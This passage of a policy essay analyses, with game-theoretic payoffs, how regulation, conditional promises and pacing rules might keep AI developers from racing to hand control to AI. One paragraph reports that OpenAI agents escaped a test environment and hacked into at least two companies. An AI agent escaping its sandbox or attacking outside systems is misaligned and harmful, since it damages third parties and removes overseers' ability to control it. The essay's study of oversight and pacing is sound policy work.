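Governments could also forbid an early handover. If both actors in the two-player example have to wait one period and learn the truth in the meantime, each can expect 27. If they have to wait but learn nothing, both will move afterwards, and each can expect 0.9 × −10 = −9, barely better than the −10 from racing immediately. Almost all the benefit of a compulsory delay comes from what the actors learn during it.

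Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, argues that a delay can even do harm. The preprint, which Qi labels "preliminary and incomplete", models two companies whose AI systems become better and safer the longer they work on them. The first to release gets 70% of the market. With Qi's numbers, the outcomes are as follows, where quality is a percentage of the highest possible level:

| Rule | Time of release | Quality at release |
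|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 32% |
| A tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 54% |
| Binding promises by both companies | 2.40 | 91% |
| The best minimum standard | 2.64 | 93% |

Qi then considers a rule under which companies must submit a finished model and wait, without improving it, while regulators examine it. Qi concludes that companies would submit earlier to release on the same date. A delay of 0.19 would then cut the quality at release from 32% to 17%.

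This conclusion doesn't follow from Qi's own formulas. The delay reduces the earnings of the first and second company by the same factor, so it doesn't change the choice between leading and following. Both would still submit their models at 0.38, and models of the same quality would reach the market 0.19 later. The argument is more convincing if only one competitor has to wait, because that company would have to submit its model earlier to match the release date of a foreign rival not subject to the rule. As Qi points out, a delay does not lower quality if the company may keep improving its model during the review.

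Minimum standards work better than a tax in Qi's model. If neither company may release an AI model below 93% quality, a company gains nothing by finishing an inferior one first. A tax is less effective because the first company to release still gets 70% of the market.

A standard is only useful if regulators can measure what it requires. The European Union requires assessments before high-risk AI systems go on sale, but its standards bodies have repeatedly been late in defining the technical details. Companies can also release their models elsewhere first. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill with safety requirements. According to Qi, the law that replaced it requires companies to disclose information but not to test quality.

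The difficulty is greater for human control, because a test can't show for certain how a system will behave once nobody can correct it. Regulators could more easily check whether people can still take back control. They might, for example, require a bank to run each department without AI for one week a year. A bank that failed would learn, while it could still retrain its staff, that it had handed more over to AI than it intended.

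### Promises to wait if others do

In principle, the two-player race has a simple solution, which is for each actor to sign a promise to wait that takes effect only if the other signs too. Signing is safe because neither actor has to wait alone, and if both keep the promise, each can expect 27 instead of −10. Neither has to pay the other, since both do the same thing. Choi and colleagues make this point about companies that want to maximise their joint profit.

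Two actors will keep the promise without a penalty if each expects the other to keep it. With three, moving alone is worth 2 more than waiting together, so each is tempted to break the promise. A charge of just over 5 on a failed handover would remove that temptation, but with five actors the charge would have to exceed 23. Liability far below 75 could therefore sustain a promise that the actors would otherwise break.

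A promise to stop regardless of what others do is harder to keep. In February 2026, as Qi recounts, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals carried on. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that in June the company called for a global agreement to slow or pause development. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026) quotes the company as wanting the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause", which is close to the idea of society's option.

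OpenAI has shown some willingness too. In July, it paused its model training after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later suggested that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development". But neither company's statement obliges it to wait. A formal agreement might break competition law, which often forbids rivals to coordinate their products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need the government's support.

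Rivals could go further and develop AI together, so that neither would need to preempt the other. In the example, a joint project would get 54 from waiting and 60 − 2 × 40 = −20 from moving at once, so it would prefer waiting by 74. Two separate actors who trust each other each prefer waiting by only 7, so a small mistake or misunderstanding is more likely to start a race between them. But a joint project restrains only its members, and an outsider could still move first. It would also concentrate a great deal of power in one organisation and leave no competitor to expose its mistakes.

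### How far do current proposals go?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz stresses that the signatories want mechanisms for future coordination, not an immediate slowdown.

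The letter changes nobody's payoffs, but verification tools would make conditional promises much more credible. The signatures may also help a little by themselves. Willison (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. In the earlier models, a shared danger could restrain rivals only if each knew that the other took it seriously, and the letter is public evidence that senior people at competing companies take it seriously.

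*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a possible law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would also pace AI development. The law's "speed limit" comes closest to dealing with a handover of control. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Unlike the review Qi describes, this rule would let the company fix the model while it waited. If the rule applied to all American developers, none would have to fall behind the others by obeying it.

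But 60 to 90 days may be too short to learn much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the rule's effect with a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a research group. Even if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years.

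Anthropic has also acted on its own. It will wait 14 days before using each frontier-advancing model to research more capable ones. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect it from theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. That estimate may be slightly too low. If it is roughly right, Anthropic gave up much less than six weeks of its lead, and the world gained correspondingly little time.

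The 14-day wait would achieve more if Anthropic kept to it, because it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the wait hopelessly inadequate. Even on Häggström's optimistic assumption that Anthropic trains six more generations of Claude before reaching a critical level, the waits would add up to 84 days.

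Congress is considering three more ambitious bills, none of which was law in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues describe the main differences:

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement | Limit on the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Federal safety standards | The regulator may limit the growth of capabilities |
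| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before release | No direct limit |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | No direct limit |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to combining the remedies above. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let the regulator require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The oversight provision protects human control directly, whereas most of the others only make AI systems safer.

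However, most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its rules would begin in July 2028, but developers expect AI to be able to take over the remaining steps of their research in 2027 or 2028. The delay could even encourage companies to automate sooner, before the rules restrict them. The government's power to order emergency halts should reduce this danger, since it would begin almost immediately. The bills also concentrate on companies that develop AI, and would do much less to stop an insurer or an army from giving too much control to a model that the regulator had already approved.

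### Do such rules protect incumbents?

Critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules that would hurt its competitors more than itself. A large company can afford auditors, lawyers and collateral more easily than a start-up can. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) makes a different complaint, that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress put business interests ahead of safety and would arguably have made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The draft would have let the government block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

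Qi's model suggests that protecting incumbents might make AI safer, because companies release their models later when they have fewer competitors. With Qi's numbers, adding a third company would move the first release forward from 0.38 to 0.17. But Qi assumes that the first company gets 70% of the market however many rivals it has and however quickly they respond. And in the earlier game, the first move came later with three actors than with two. Qi's model is therefore weak support for keeping competitors out, which could also let a few protected companies charge higher prices and gain more political power.

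The objection is stronger against some rules than others. Requiring collateral burdens companies with little money most, while requiring a wait before using a new model for research burdens the company with the best model most, so the wait is hard to see as a trick by the leader. Governments can also exempt small companies from most rules, but not companies able to build the most dangerous systems, because a single exempt company could start a race among all the others.

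### What if rivals abroad refuse to wait?

A national law does not restrain foreign companies or governments. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If American companies were six months ahead of their Chinese rivals, a rule that delayed the American companies by two months would cut their lead by a third.

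According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei's earlier essay combined negotiations with export controls on chips. Lifland doubts this is enough, because the American lead is much shorter than the many years safety requires. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If China raced anyway, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

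The two-player example gives some support to being the first to show restraint. Suppose a law visibly prevents one state from handing over control to AI. Its rival no longer has to fear coming second, so the rival does better by waiting too. Restraint by one side can therefore end a race driven only by mutual fear. This fails if the rival takes the danger much less seriously, because it would then take advantage of the law.

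If the alternative is a race in which both states move, restraint is worthwhile when the probability y that the rival responds by waiting satisfies

27y − 40(1 − y) > −10,

which means that y must be above 45%. The state could reduce its risk by writing the law so that it lapses if inspectors or intelligence agencies find that the rival is about to hand over control. If the warning came in time, the state could still move and would get −10, no less than if it had raced from the start. If the warning came too late, it would get −40. A government that wants to wait first therefore has good reason to invest in verification before it passes the law.
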